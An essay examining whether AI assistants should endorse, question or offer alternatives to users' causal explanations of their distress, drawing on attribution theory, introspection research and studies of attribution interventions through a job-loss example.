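# Should an AI assistant question a user's explanation of their own suffering?

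## What does it mean to question someone's explanation of their suffering?

People who are suffering usually have some idea why. Psychologists use the terms "causal explanation" and "attribution" for a person's account of why something bad happened to them or why they feel as they do. Friends, doctors and therapists have always had to decide how to respond to these explanations. AI assistants, meaning general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, now face the same decision because many people talk to them about their distress. An assistant can go along with the user's explanation, not comment on it, ask about it or suggest a different one.

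Suppose a user writes:

> I've been low since I lost my job in March. It happened because I'm not cut out for this kind of work.

The user reports a feeling (low mood since March) and an event (the loss of a job), then makes a causal claim (they lost it because they lack what the work demands). An assistant has different grounds for believing each. The user is best placed to report the low mood. A letter from the employer could confirm the job loss. The causal claim is an inference that depends on decisions the user may not have witnessed and on a comparison with colleagues who kept their jobs.

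The word "since" also implies that the job loss caused the low mood. It probably did, but the low mood could have started earlier and hurt the user's work, in which case the user has the order backwards.

### The features of an explanation

People search for causes most when an event is both bad and unexpected, according to Weiner (2018). Losing a job is often both. People come up with many different causes, so researchers compare them by a few shared features.

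Three of these features come from *Learned Helplessness in Humans* (Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale, 1978). Learned helplessness is the passivity that sets in when people or animals learn to expect that nothing they do will affect an outcome. Abramson and colleagues argued that in humans the damage depends on what the person thinks the cause was.

An explanation is *internal* if the person thinks the outcome was more likely to happen to them than to relevant others, and *external* if they think it was just as likely to happen to those others. The others must be relevant because a struggling graduate student in mathematics gets no comfort from knowing that most people cannot do topology. "I'm not cut out for it" is internal because it implies that a better-suited colleague would have kept the job.

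A *stable* cause lasts or keeps coming back, and an *unstable* one passes. A *global* cause affects many parts of life, and a *specific* one only a few. To show how far helplessness can spread, Abramson and colleagues describe an accountant who loses his job. In one version, he cannot start his tax return or look for work, and he also neglects his children and avoids his friends. In the other, he puts off the tax return and the job search but remains a good father and good company.

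The three features combine into eight types of explanation. Abramson and colleagues illustrated them with a student who does badly on a mathematics test. The same grid for the lost job might look like this.

| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Internal, global | "I'm no good at anything." | "I was exhausted and everything suffered." |
| Internal, specific | "I'm not cut out for this kind of work." | "I was sick of that one project." |
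| External, global | "Employers don't want people my age." | "The whole economy was in a slump." |
| External, specific | "This trade is dying." | "The firm lost its biggest client in February." |

According to the reformulated theory of learned helplessness, people who attribute their helplessness to something that affects many parts of their life will also feel helpless in new situations. If they think the cause is permanent, the helplessness lasts longer, and if they think the cause lies in themselves, their self-esteem falls.

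Weiner's (1985) *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion* gave more weight to another feature, *controllability*. Tiredness and effort are both internal and unstable, but a person can decide to try harder and usually cannot decide to stop being tired. Someone other than the sufferer may also control the cause, as when an employer decides to cut an employee's job.

The user's phrase "not cut out for" plainly means low aptitude, which is the standard example of a cause that people see as internal, stable and uncontrollable. The user's explanation is also fairly specific.

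That classification is uncertain, because all of these features are matters of degree and depend on how the speaker sees the cause. Weiner points out that ability looks unstable to someone who thinks they can learn. The wording alone also doesn't show whether "this kind of work" means telephone sales or every job the user has ever trained for. The second meaning would make the explanation nearly global.

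### Validating a feeling without endorsing its cause

Validation means acknowledging that a feeling is real and understandable without judging what caused it, while endorsement means agreeing with the person about the cause or who is to blame. *Communication in youth mental health clinical encounters* makes the same distinction, defining validation as understanding and accepting another person's inner experience, which is different from agreeing or approving. Young people quoted in the paper said a lack of validation in crisis care added to their distress, and one complained that staff went straight to fixing the problem. Harvard Health's *Validation*, written for parents, addresses the worry that sympathy will sound like approval and suggests lines such as "I can see how this has been so upsetting."

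In practice, the difference can depend on what the assistant sympathises with. An assistant might tell the user, "Losing a job hits most people hard, so it makes sense that you've been low." It might instead write, "Of course you're low, it's awful to find out you're not suited to your work." Both are warm, but the second ties the feeling to the user's theory about the job loss, which implies that the theory is right. *What Students Want to Hear After Failure* (2026) gives professors a model sentence for sympathising with a setback without taking a position on why it happened: "I can see why this is frustrating; that reaction makes sense."

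*What do we know about medical invalidation and related concepts* (2026), a literature review, cites definitions of validation that cover thoughts and behaviour as well as feelings. Bell, in *Validation*, a text about helping people who are considering suicide, accepts that a clinician can validate a mistaken judgement, though this is trickier and takes a different approach. For instance, an assistant could say that many people reach a harsh conclusion about themselves after losing a job, which makes the thought understandable even if it is false.

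There is some evidence that comfort and agreement vary independently in what assistants write. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. Two other language models then scored 8,930 replies on nine behaviours. A factor analysis grouped the behaviours that tended to occur together into three clusters: comforting the user (Soothe), offering a new perspective (Reframe) and agreeing with the user's causal or moral account (Endorse). The correlation between Soothe and Endorse was 0.04, so how comforting a reply was gave almost no clue to whether it agreed with the user.

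Endorsement was also the hardest of the three to spot. Two clinically trained raters agreed well about comfort (0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but only moderately about endorsement (0.40). Lay readers, by majority vote, caught 60% of the instances that both trained raters had marked.

One reason may be that an assistant can endorse a claim without stating it. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) scores emotional validation separately from acceptance of the user's framing (working within the assumptions of the question). If an assistant answers the job-loss message with a list of careers that might suit the user better, the list presupposes that the user's explanation is right, even though the assistant never says so.

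### Five kinds of reply

An assistant's options run from full agreement with the causal claim to flat rejection of it.

| Kind of reply | What happens to the causal claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse | The assistant agrees with it | "It sounds as if this work was never right for you, and that's a painful thing to find out." |
| Validate only | The assistant leaves it open | "Losing a job is a real blow, and it makes sense that you've been low since March." |
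| Ask | The assistant asks what it rests on | "What happened around that time that made you feel you weren't cut out for it?" |
| Offer an alternative | The assistant puts another cause beside it | "People also lose jobs because a budget shrinks or a manager changes; could something like that have played a part?" |
| Contradict | The assistant rejects it | "That isn't why it happened, because you're perfectly capable of this work." |

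Questioning an explanation means asking about it, offering an alternative or contradicting it. These are listed from least to most forceful, not ranked by merit. Real replies also combine approaches, most often by validating the feeling first.

The scoring guide that Chi and colleagues wrote for their judges makes similar distinctions. On its scale for reappraisal (changing how someone interprets a situation), inviting the user to consider other explanations scores lower than supplying one. Under the guide, a contradiction must include an opposing judgment about blame, "not merely a new explanation". The guide fits the job-loss message imperfectly, because its test for endorsing an interpretation covers claims about other people's motives and how things will turn out, while this user's claim is about their own aptitude.

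The boundaries are also blurry. "What happened around that time?" is an open question that the user can answer either way. "Is it possible there were other reasons?" is also phrased as a question, but it leans towards a different answer, and Chi and colleagues would score it as reappraisal. An assistant that writes "Are you sure about that?" comes close to contradicting the user.

Contradiction often sounds kind, but even a gently worded "You didn't do anything wrong" is a verdict. In the factor analysis, contradictions like this loaded mainly on Reframe (0.49) but also on Soothe (0.35), so they share something with plain comfort. Telling the job-loss user that they are perfectly capable is reassuring, but the assistant has never seen their work. It would have to know what happened in March to either endorse or reject the user's claim.

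### How many people bring distress to chatbots

Estimates of how many US adults use chatbots for emotional support range from about one in ten to one in four, mostly because researchers ask different questions. In February, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), and one in ten said they use chatbots this way. The share was 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those aged 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). About a week after that survey, KFF, a health policy organisation, asked 1,343 US adults about "mental health or emotional well-being" and got 16%. Stade, Tait and colleagues (2026) found 24% in *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health*.

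Young people seem to be using chatbots for emotional support more often. A study by the research organisation RAND found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier (Washington Times, 2026). *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) gives a figure of nearly 3% for adolescents in England. The two countries are unlikely to differ that much, and some of the gap probably comes from the wording of the survey questions.

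Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, tried to pool the surveys and estimated that about 27% of AI users seek mental health support from AI. Published figures range from 3% to 70%. Some surveys count companionship as support, and others do not define their terms. Polls that verified respondents' identity averaged 19%, while the rest averaged 35.8%, which suggests that more careful surveys find lower rates.

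Nearly a third of adults who use generative AI turn to it for emotional support or other help with their mental health, according to a study covered in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026). In the same study, the share was almost half among users in severe psychological distress, which is troubling because they have the most to lose from a bad reply.

### Two ways to get it wrong

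Two people could send the job-loss message word for word. The first worked for a firm that lost its largest client in February and then laid off everyone it had hired in the previous two years. The second had received poor reviews for three years from two patient managers and dreaded every Monday.

If the assistant endorses the first user's account, it confirms something false and harmful, and the user may leave a trade they were good at. There is some evidence that such beliefs affect more than mood. In *Psychological and Behavioral Consequences of Job Loss*, Prussia, Kinicki and Bracker (1993) surveyed 79 manufacturing workers a month before they permanently lost their jobs, and checked 18 months later whether they had found work. Workers who attributed the loss to something lasting about themselves had lower expectations of finding a job, and those lower expectations were linked to a lower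 chance of finding one. This was a small survey, not an experiment, so it cannot establish that talking someone out of the explanation would have helped them.

The second user's account is true, so an assistant that brings up budgets and restructuring undermines it and may send the user back into another job they will hate and lose. The questioning can also distress the user. The psychologist Marsha Linehan described "invalidating environments", in which others tell a person that they have misread their own experience and put that experience down to some undesirable trait. Kuo, Fitzpatrick and colleagues note in *The who and what of validation* (2022) that earlier theory and research associate invalidation with escalating negative emotion. An assistant that steers a user away from their own view for their own good could also be accused of paternalism.

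The second error looks worse when the true account blames somebody else. If a woman says her manager forced her out because she reported him for harassment, and she is right, an assistant that suggests he may just have been under stress is teaching her to doubt what she saw. Chi and colleagues, who mostly worry about endorsement, accept that moral agreement can be appropriate when someone has treated a user unfairly.

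The pain an explanation causes is also a poor guide to whether it is wrong. The second user's explanation is accurate and painful, while "My boss was jealous of me" might be false and rather comforting. Explanations can also be partly right. The lost client may explain why the firm cut anyone, while a poor fit explains why it cut this person rather than a colleague. An assistant that replaces one of these causes with the other misleads the user, even if the cause it names is real.

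Validating the feeling without addressing the cause seems to avoid both errors, and it may often be the best reply available. But it leaves the first user believing something false, and that user may well hear sympathy without comment as agreement. The assistant cannot tell from the original two sentences which of the two users it is talking to. It could find out by asking, provided the user knows the answer.

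## How well can the person, or the assistant, know the cause?

The user in the job-loss example knows better than anyone that they feel low, but may not know why the firm let them go. Their claim that losing the job caused the low mood falls between these two in how well they can know it. It concerns their own mind, as the feeling does, but psychologists have argued for half a century over how well people know how their own minds work.

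Someone can have great authority about what they feel but much less about why. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) accepted that people know their own history and sensations, and know their emotions and plans better than an observer does. But they doubted that people can observe the mental process that leads from a cause to a reaction.

### What people miss about their own reasons

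In one study, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when the interviewer asked for their reasons. When the interviewer suggested that position might have mattered, almost everyone denied it.

Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1970 experiment in which Storms and Nisbett gave people with insomnia a placebo before bed on two nights. Some participants believed the pill would make them alert and speed up their heart, so they could blame it for feeling agitated. They reported falling asleep 28% faster than before. Others believed the pill would relax them, and they reported taking 42% longer than before. The researchers thought that people who still felt agitated after a calming pill concluded that their worries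 must be especially bad.

In interviews afterwards, participants who had fallen asleep faster said that an exam had gone well, or that things were improving with a girlfriend or roommate. Almost all the participants insisted that they had forgotten about the pill after taking it. If their beliefs about the pill did change their sleep, their explanations were sincere and sensible but wrong.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people who explain their reactions are mostly judging which causes seem plausible, using theories often picked up from their culture. Many of these theories are right. Someone who dislikes a stranger for hitting them knows why. Mistakes are more likely when the real cause is small, dull or forgotten. The people with insomnia blamed stress or even neurosis and overlooked overheated rooms, smoking before bed and irregular hours. Stress is also hard to disprove as an explanation,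 because a bad night seems to confirm it, and someone who sleeps well during a very stressful week can attribute that to exhaustion.

Outsiders may be no better at identifying the cause than the person is. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a file about a woman applying to work at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her and then estimated how much each detail had affected their ratings. Their estimates matched the real effects almost perfectly for her intelligence (a correlation of 0.94), but not for how much they liked her (-0.31). Another group, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect their judgment. They were about as accurate as the readers on every rating, and the two groups' answers correlated at between 0.77 and 0.99.

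Language models learn from human writing, so an AI assistant has probably absorbed many of the theories its users hold about why people get sad or lose jobs. When the assistant finds a user's explanation plausible, both may be relying on the same folk theory, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that the explanation is true.

### How well the finding has held up

Nisbett and Wilson chose their situations largely because they expected people to explain them wrongly, so the error rate in their studies is a poor guide to how often people are wrong in everyday life. They acknowledged this, and also that their own predictions of what would sway people were no better than the participants' reports. They conceded that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Critics objected that the theory never defined the mental processes that people supposedly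 cannot report, and a reanalysis of the crisis-centre data found evidence that the readers had some access to their own mental processes. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called Nisbett and Wilson's paper perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but noted that no empirical research programme had continued its work.

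The best evidence that introspection can be accurate comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which reports five studies with 1,144 people. In some of them, participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, each described by nine attributes such as size and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these answers with the weights that best explained their choices. The average correlation for homes was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, while 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44. When people chose between films, the average correlation was 0.57.

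Morris and colleagues also paid observers to work out the weights from a complete record of someone else's choices. The observers did fairly well, but the people who had made the choices did better. This suggests that people know some things about their own decisions that others don't learn from watching them.

These results don't readily extend to explaining a low mood. The participants saw all nine attributes on the screen, and the researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. A person who has felt low since March has no such list of possible causes. Individual accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits that Morris and colleagues measured reliably predicted it. Those traits included how much insight people thought they had, so an assistant should not assume that a user who sounds self-aware is right about the cause.

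*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to sceptics about introspection, argues that they have confused the causes of a mental process with the process itself, and that introspection can fairly be expected to reveal only the process. On this view, a shopper might know how they made up their mind without knowing that the position of the stockings influenced them. This may answer the sceptics, but it gives little support to the job-loss user's explanation, which is a claim about causes.

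An assistant can more usefully treat the person's account as evidence to combine with other evidence. Ericsson and Simon took this view of verbal reports in 1984, in a passage quoted in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*. Some clinicians do something similar. *Perceived Causal Networks* describes a method that maps a patient's problems using the patient's own beliefs about what causes what. These beliefs may differ from the real causes, but they show how patients think about themselves and their problems.

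### Does low mood distort judgement or sharpen it?

Low mood could affect how a person explains their situation in two ways. It may bring bad memories to mind, so that someone who asks what went wrong at work remembers mostly failures. People may also use the mood itself as information, as Schwarz and Clore (2003) came to think. Looking back on their early research, they recall that the memory theory did not seem quite right to them, because on good days things just felt better, without much remembering of happy events.

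In an early test of this idea, reported in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, 61 undergraduates described a recent happy or sad event in vivid detail and then judged their lives as a whole. Those who described a sad event were less satisfied with their lives. The job-loss user might similarly treat feeling terrible as a sign that they had been terrible at the job, though the experiment tested judgments of life satisfaction, not of causes.

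The theory of depressive realism suggests the opposite. In 1979, Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson gave students a button and a light that flashed occasionally, and asked them how much control the button gave them. Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?* recounts that they had expected depressed people to underestimate their influence, but the depressed students judged their control more accurately than the others did. If depression made people more realistic in general, an assistant would have a reason to trust a depressed user's bleak explanation more.

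Later research gives little support to that idea. *Depressive realism* (Moore and Fresco, 2012) pooled 75 studies of 7,305 people and found a tiny overall effect of 0.07 standard deviations. On average, both groups were too positive, depressed people by 0.14 standard deviations and the others by 0.29. The effect was larger in studies that had no objective standard to check answers against, which counts against a theory about accuracy.

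Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, ran a preregistered replication with samples of 246 and 134 people. They found no link between depressive symptoms and either overconfidence or the illusion of control. *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample* reports that depressed patients and non-depressed participants misjudged their control to about the same extent.

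Even the original result came from a task with a button and a light, which did not test whether depressed people are right about why they lost a job or a partner. For common life events, there is some evidence of the opposite tendency. PsyPost's *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias* reports that Maffly-Kipp, Strunk and colleagues found an association between depression and a pessimistic bias. But an average bias cannot show whether a particular person is wrong, and some depressed people really were bad at their jobs.

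People's explanations of their low mood also change. Reinhold, Trudzik and Brütt (2024), in *Examining illness perceptions over time*, asked 471 people in Germany with at least mild depressive symptoms to name the main causes of their psychological complaints, and asked again a year later. People named 987 causes the first time and repeated only 489 of them. Problems at work recurred 57% of the time and unspecific stress 22%. Some of this change is reasonable, since circumstances change in a year and a person can have more causes than they have room to list. But it suggests that an assistant often hears one of several explanations that a person might give.

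Treatment may also influence the explanation. In the second interview, people who had received professional help had roughly two to four times the odds of naming their childhood or parental home as a cause. Therapists may have drawn their attention to it, or people with difficult childhoods may be more likely to seek help. Reinhold and colleagues cannot separate these possibilities. More seriously, therapists have sometimes suggested the memories on which an explanation is based.

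### The assistant hears one side

The user knows far more about this job loss than the assistant does. They remember the years before it, the manager's tone when breaking the news, and who else was in the room. They can also ring a former colleague and ask what happened. The assistant has only the two sentences the user wrote and cannot hear the user's voice.

The assistant instead has general knowledge, and can tell the user that firms often cut staff after losing a client. General or second-hand knowledge can be more accurate than a person's own judgement. In an experiment described in Scientific American's *Peers Know You Better Than You Do*, women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Those who learned how much another woman had enjoyed meeting the same man made half as many wrong predictions as those who read a short biography of him. But that experiment was about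 predicting enjoyment, and the helpful information came from someone who had met the man, whereas the assistant has never met the manager.

The assistant also depends on what the user chooses to mention. Even an honest user may leave out important details, because their explanation affects what seems relevant. Someone who thinks they were bad at the job will mention the two deadlines they missed but may leave out the hiring freeze, because it seems unrelated. Someone who thinks the boss was jealous will remember the snubs and may leave out the deadlines.

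More detail does not necessarily fix this. After twenty messages, the assistant may have ten facts that all support the user's explanation, but if the user chose them because they fit, they are much weaker evidence than ten facts picked at random. Some causes are also easy to overlook because they consist of something that did not happen. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people rarely cite these when they explain their judgements. In the job-loss case, the overlooked cause might be that the firm never provided training.

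An assistant can partly correct for this by asking about facts the user's explanation would not have prompted them to mention. It could ask whether anyone else lost their job, or what was in the user's last few performance reviews. Asking "What else did you do badly?" would only produce more of the same evidence.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much a single answer can matter. In an example with invented numbers, the assistant starts with a probability of 0.3 that poor work caused the user's job loss. The probability that the user would blame themselves is 0.8 if poor work was the cause and 0.5 if it was not.

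The user does blame themselves. To update, the assistant multiplies each starting probability by the chance of hearing that claim, which gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 if poor work was the cause and 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 if it was not. The claim therefore raises the probability that poor work was the cause from 0.3 to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.35), or about 0.41, but the explanation is still more likely false than true.

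Now the assistant asks whether anyone else lost their job, and the user says the firm dismissed half the team. Suppose the probability of such a mass dismissal is 0.2 if poor work was the cause and 0.6 if it was not. The same calculation lowers the probability that poor work was the cause to about 0.19. If the user had said there was no mass dismissal, it would have risen to about 0.58.

| What the assistant learns | Chance of this if poor work was the cause | Chance of this if it was not | Updated probability that poor work was the cause |
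|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | 0.30 |
| The user blames themselves | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| The user then says the firm dismissed half the team | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| The user instead says there was no mass dismissal | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.58 |

Whichever answer the user gives about the team, it changes the probability more than their self-blame did. The assistant could not have worked out that answer from general knowledge of redundancies. If it had told the user "It probably wasn't your work" without asking, it would have been offering reassurance with 59% confidence. Asking would have given it either a much better basis for saying that or a reason not to say it.

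Suppose the user in this example is so low that they would blame themselves with probability 0.75 even if their work was fine. Their self-blame then raises the probability that the work was poor only from 0.30 to about 0.31, so it is almost useless as evidence of poor work. But it still isn't evidence that the work was good, so an assistant would be mistaken to reason, "you're depressed, so you must be wrong about this."

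The sums are simplified because they treat poor work as either the cause or not the cause, when it could be one of several causes. If the firm dismissed the weaker half of the team, a mass dismissal is compatible with poor work and the 0.2 is too low. The sums also treat the user's self-blame and the mass dismissal as independent evidence, but someone who watched half their colleagues leave would probably be less inclined to blame themselves. If they still do, they may know something about how the firm chose. The assistant could ask how the firm decided who stayed.

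### What humility requires

Epistemic humility means holding a belief no more firmly than the evidence justifies and being willing to revise it. A user with this humility would treat "I'm not cut out for this" as a possible explanation, however certain it feels. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people feel most certain when they can think of only a few causes, all obvious and plausible, which can easily happen when the real cause is something else. The user can still be sure that they feel low, and they need not accept a chatbot's theory about a workplace it has never seen. Weighing rival causes is also hard for someone who has just lost their job, so the assistant should do more of it.

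The assistant can say from general knowledge that people often lose jobs for reasons unrelated to their ability, but it cannot tell a particular user that this is what happened to them. It should also give the user's word the weight that a careful listener would give anyone with the same access to the facts. Trusting the user less because of a prejudice about depressed people would be testimonial injustice.

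None of this is a reason to treat the user's account as proven. An assistant that agrees with the account makes a judgment about the cause, just as it would by contradicting it, even if agreeing can look like modest deference to someone who was there. If the user goes on to describe years of poor reviews, the assistant can reasonably assume the account is right. If the firm never gave a reason and the user has no way to find one out, the assistant can say that neither of them knows why it happened.

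## Does changing the explanation relieve the distress?

An assistant may question a user's explanation because it could be false, or because a different one might make the user feel better. Psychologists have tested the second idea since the 1960s by giving people new explanations for their insomnia, bad grades and everyday setbacks. The results are most consistent for grades, and there is much less evidence that a new explanation makes people feel better.

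### How an explanation could cause depression

The theory of learned helplessness began with research on animals. *Improving the Academic Performance of College Students with Brief Attributional Interventions* (Wilson, Damiani and Shelton, 2002) recounts that dogs that could not stop a series of electric shocks later had more trouble learning than dogs that received the same shocks but could end them. Humans are harder to predict, because one person may give up after an uncontrollable loss while another who suffers the same loss does not.

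Abramson and colleagues traced the difference to how each person explains the loss, because the explanation affects what they expect to happen next. Someone who expects to stay powerless stops trying, is slow to notice when their efforts do work, and becomes sad.

If the user who lost their job had concluded "I'm no good at anything," they would expect every application to fail, so they might not send any. If they had concluded that the firm let people go because it lost its biggest client, they would have no such reason to expect failure elsewhere. In a 1989 revision of the theory, Abramson, Metalsky and Alloy emphasized attributing events to stable and global causes, which they thought made people prone to a type of depression they called "hopelessness depression."

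The theory implies that treatment should move people towards external, unstable and specific explanations of their failures. Abramson and colleagues recommended this only when the person's existing explanation is unrealistic, which excludes a user who really was bad at the job.

### How strong is the link?

Depressed people tend to explain bad events more pessimistically. Across 75 studies from 1976 to 1984, depression had an average correlation of about 0.2 with each of the three features of a pessimistic explanation (that the cause is internal, stable and global). In 28 studies of children and adolescents, the correlation between depression and pessimistic explanations of bad events was 0.41. But most of these studies measured explanations and depression at the same time, so they cannot show which came first, and depression might produce the pessimistic explanations.

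Longitudinal studies get around part of this problem by measuring people's explanations first and their depression later. There are at least 52 of them, with 12,594 participants. The average correlations between pessimistic explanations of bad events and later depression range from 0.22 to 0.30, depending on which features the questionnaire measured. Those figures still flatter the theory, because people with pessimistic explanations tended to be more depressed at the start, and people who are depressed now are more likely to be depressed in six months. A regression can separate the two:

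later depression = β₁ × earlier explanations + β₂ × earlier depression

With every quantity measured in standard deviations, β₁ averaged 0.10 in the 47 samples that reported enough data. If two people are equally depressed today but one person's explanations are one standard deviation more pessimistic, the equation predicts that this person will later be 0.1 standard deviations more depressed, which is one point on a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 10 points.

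The real effect could be larger than this, because the questionnaires are unreliable and random error in a predictor usually makes its effect look smaller. On one widely used questionnaire, the items on whether people see themselves as the cause of a bad event had a reliability of only 0.34, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent answers. Adjusting for earlier depression also excludes from the estimate any harm the explanations did before the study began. But the real effect could also be smaller, since something else, such as a run of real failures, might cause both the pessimism and the later depression.

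Users tell an assistant about events in their own lives, but people in only two of the 57 samples explained such events. Nearly all the samples were asked about imaginary events ("you go on a date and it goes badly", for example). The figure of 0.10 therefore describes a general habit of explanation, and one person's belief about why they lost their job might matter much more or not at all.

### Pills that did nothing

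Surveys cannot show what happens when somebody changes an explanation. The earliest experiments tried to change how people explained their own bodily arousal. Nisbett and Wilson describe one from 1966. Nisbett and Schachter gave people a placebo that they said would cause palpitations and trembling hands, then gave them electric shocks of rising intensity. These people accepted four times as much current as people who had only the shocks to explain how their bodies felt.

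In 1970, Storms and Nisbett applied the same idea to a real complaint by giving people with insomnia a placebo before bed. They reasoned that how people explain their insomnia can make it worse. A person lies awake, decides they must be neurotic, worries about that, and stays awake longer. Psychologists call this an exacerbation cycle. Blaming a pill instead should break the cycle. Participants who could blame the pill did fall asleep faster, but the only evidence was their own reports of when they went to bed and when they fell asleep.

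Other researchers soon had trouble repeating the result. *Attribution theory, insomnia, and the reverse placebo effect* (1975) reports an attempt with 42 people with insomnia, using a measurement method the researchers considered more accurate. People who believed they had taken an arousing pill did not fall asleep faster. They showed an ordinary placebo reaction, meaning the pill had roughly the effect they expected. In *The power of suggestion*, Bootzin, Herman and Nicassio (1976) tested another 48 people and also found only ordinary suggestion effects. They doubted that the original effect was reliable or useful in treatment. However, according to Wilson, Damiani and Shelton, at least one later team did reproduce it.

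Even where these experiments worked, it isn't clear that anyone's explanation changed. Only 3 of 12 people interviewed after the shock experiment said they had put their symptoms down to the pill, and the people with insomnia said they had forgotten about their pills. If a new explanation helped them, it did so without their noticing. An assistant works by talking, so it would have to change an explanation that the user can put into words, and these experiments provide little evidence about whether that relieves distress.

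The researchers also lied to participants about the pill. An assistant would be doing much the same thing if it told an anxious user "it's probably just the coffee" without knowing whether they drink coffee.

### Forty worried students

By the early 1980s, attribution therapy (treating people by changing their causal explanations) had produced weak results, and attempts to use it for depression had failed. In *Improving the Academic Performance of College Freshmen*, Wilson and Linville (1982) thought researchers had been changing the wrong feature of these explanations. Most had tried to shift people's explanations from internal causes to external ones. But learning that traffic noise keeps you awake is little comfort, because the traffic will be there tomorrow. Learning that you have a cold might be more comforting, because a cold is internal but will pass. Wilson and Linville therefore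 tried to shift people's explanations from stable causes to unstable ones.

The participants were 40 first-year students at Duke University who worried about their work, had a grade average of 3.5 or lower on a 4-point scale, and felt they could have done better in their first semester. The experimenter told each student that the study was a survey about college life. She then showed half of them, chosen at random, what she described as earlier results from older students. They read that 67% had found their first-year grades lower than expected and that 62% had improved significantly since their first semester. They also watched videos of four older students whose grades had risen steadily, in one case from 2.0 to 2.6 to 3.2. The other half saw neither the results nor the videos.

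Nobody told the students why their own grades were poor. They could conclude that their problems were temporary and think of a cause themselves, such as homesickness or not yet knowing how to study at college.

| Outcome | Saw that grades usually improve | Did not see this |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on practice questions for a graduate entrance exam | 70% | 58% |
| Left college by the end of the second year | 1 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
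| Change in grade average after a year | +0.34 | −0.05 |
| How pleased they were with their first year, at the first session (7-point scale) | 3.65 | 4.85 |

Wilson and Linville called the results "nothing less than dramatic". That would be a fair description for a session with a few videos, but the numbers are fragile because the dropout counts differed by only four students. They reported a p-value of 0.059 for this difference, using an approximation. An exact test on the same counts gives about 0.18, which means that if the videos had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in almost one experiment in five.

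The grades have a different problem, which is that the treated group started lower. Among the students who stayed and let the researchers see their transcripts, those who saw the videos started with an average of 2.58 and the others with 2.87. Adding the changes in the table gives final averages of about 2.92 and 2.82, so most of the apparent benefit comes from the gap at the start. People who do unusually badly once tend to do better next time whatever anyone tells them, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Wilson and Linville thought this explanation unlikely because the initial difference was not statistically significant, but they conceded in a footnote that they could not rule it out. In 1984 Block and Lanning published a critical reanalysis of the data.

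Wilson and Linville published two more experiments in 1985. When all three were combined, the improvement in grades remained significant, at 0.41 points for men and 0.13 for women, though later studies did not find this difference between the sexes. The combined result is better evidence than the first experiment, which had only 40 students and would not be convincing alone.

### Better grades without better moods

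The second part of the experiment bears more directly on distress. Half of the students in each group listed all the reasons they could think of why some students' grades improve after the first year, and marked the ones that applied to them. The rest wrote about why the divorce rate was falling in some states.

Seeing the statistics and videos had no effect on the students' reported mood, but the students who saw them were at first less pleased with how their year was going. Wilson and Linville suggested that the information may have drawn their attention to their current problems. Listing reasons did improve mood, from 23.25 to 26.30 on a scale that ran up to 40. But a week later the difference was gone, and listing reasons had no detectable effect on grades or dropout.

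So one treatment improved the students' work and another improved their mood, but neither improved both. Wilson and Linville attributed this to two separate mental systems, one that drives behaviour and another that produces what people say about themselves. They advised practitioners to decide which of the two they wanted to change. A simpler possibility is that a few minutes of hopeful thinking briefly lifts most people's mood. Both accounts are guesses, because there were only ten students in each combination of conditions.

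Whichever is right, an assistant could easily misjudge whether a new explanation has helped, because how a user feels at the end of a conversation is a poor measure of that. If it told the job-loss user how often people in their position find similar work within a year, the user might feel no better that evening but still send out more applications. If it helped them list hopeful reasons, they might thank it and benefit in no other way.

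It is also unclear whether the students came to explain their grades differently. At the second session, a week after the first, Wilson and Linville asked how much stable and unstable causes contributed to their academic problems, but the answers "did not yield useful information". Students who saw the videos did expect larger long-run improvements than those who did not (0.45 grade points versus 0.24). But students who expected more improvement did not go on to improve more; the correlation was negative (−0.31), though not statistically significant. The improvement in grades, if it was real, might have had some other cause, such as relief at learning that others had struggled too.

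### Why the students' experience differs from honest questioning

The students believed they were helping with a survey. They did not know that the researchers had picked them because they were worried, or that the session was meant to improve their grades. The older students in the videos were real and told the truth about their majors and hobbies, but Wilson and Linville had invented the grades they reported so that each person appeared to improve steadily. Some weeks later, the researchers described the study to the participants and asked for permission to see their transcripts.

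An assistant would be deceiving someone who came to it for help if it invented former users who had "felt just like you" and then found better jobs. It could honestly share real statistics, like those on the page of survey results. But the experiment cannot show whether the page would have worked alone, because every student who read it also saw the doctored videos.

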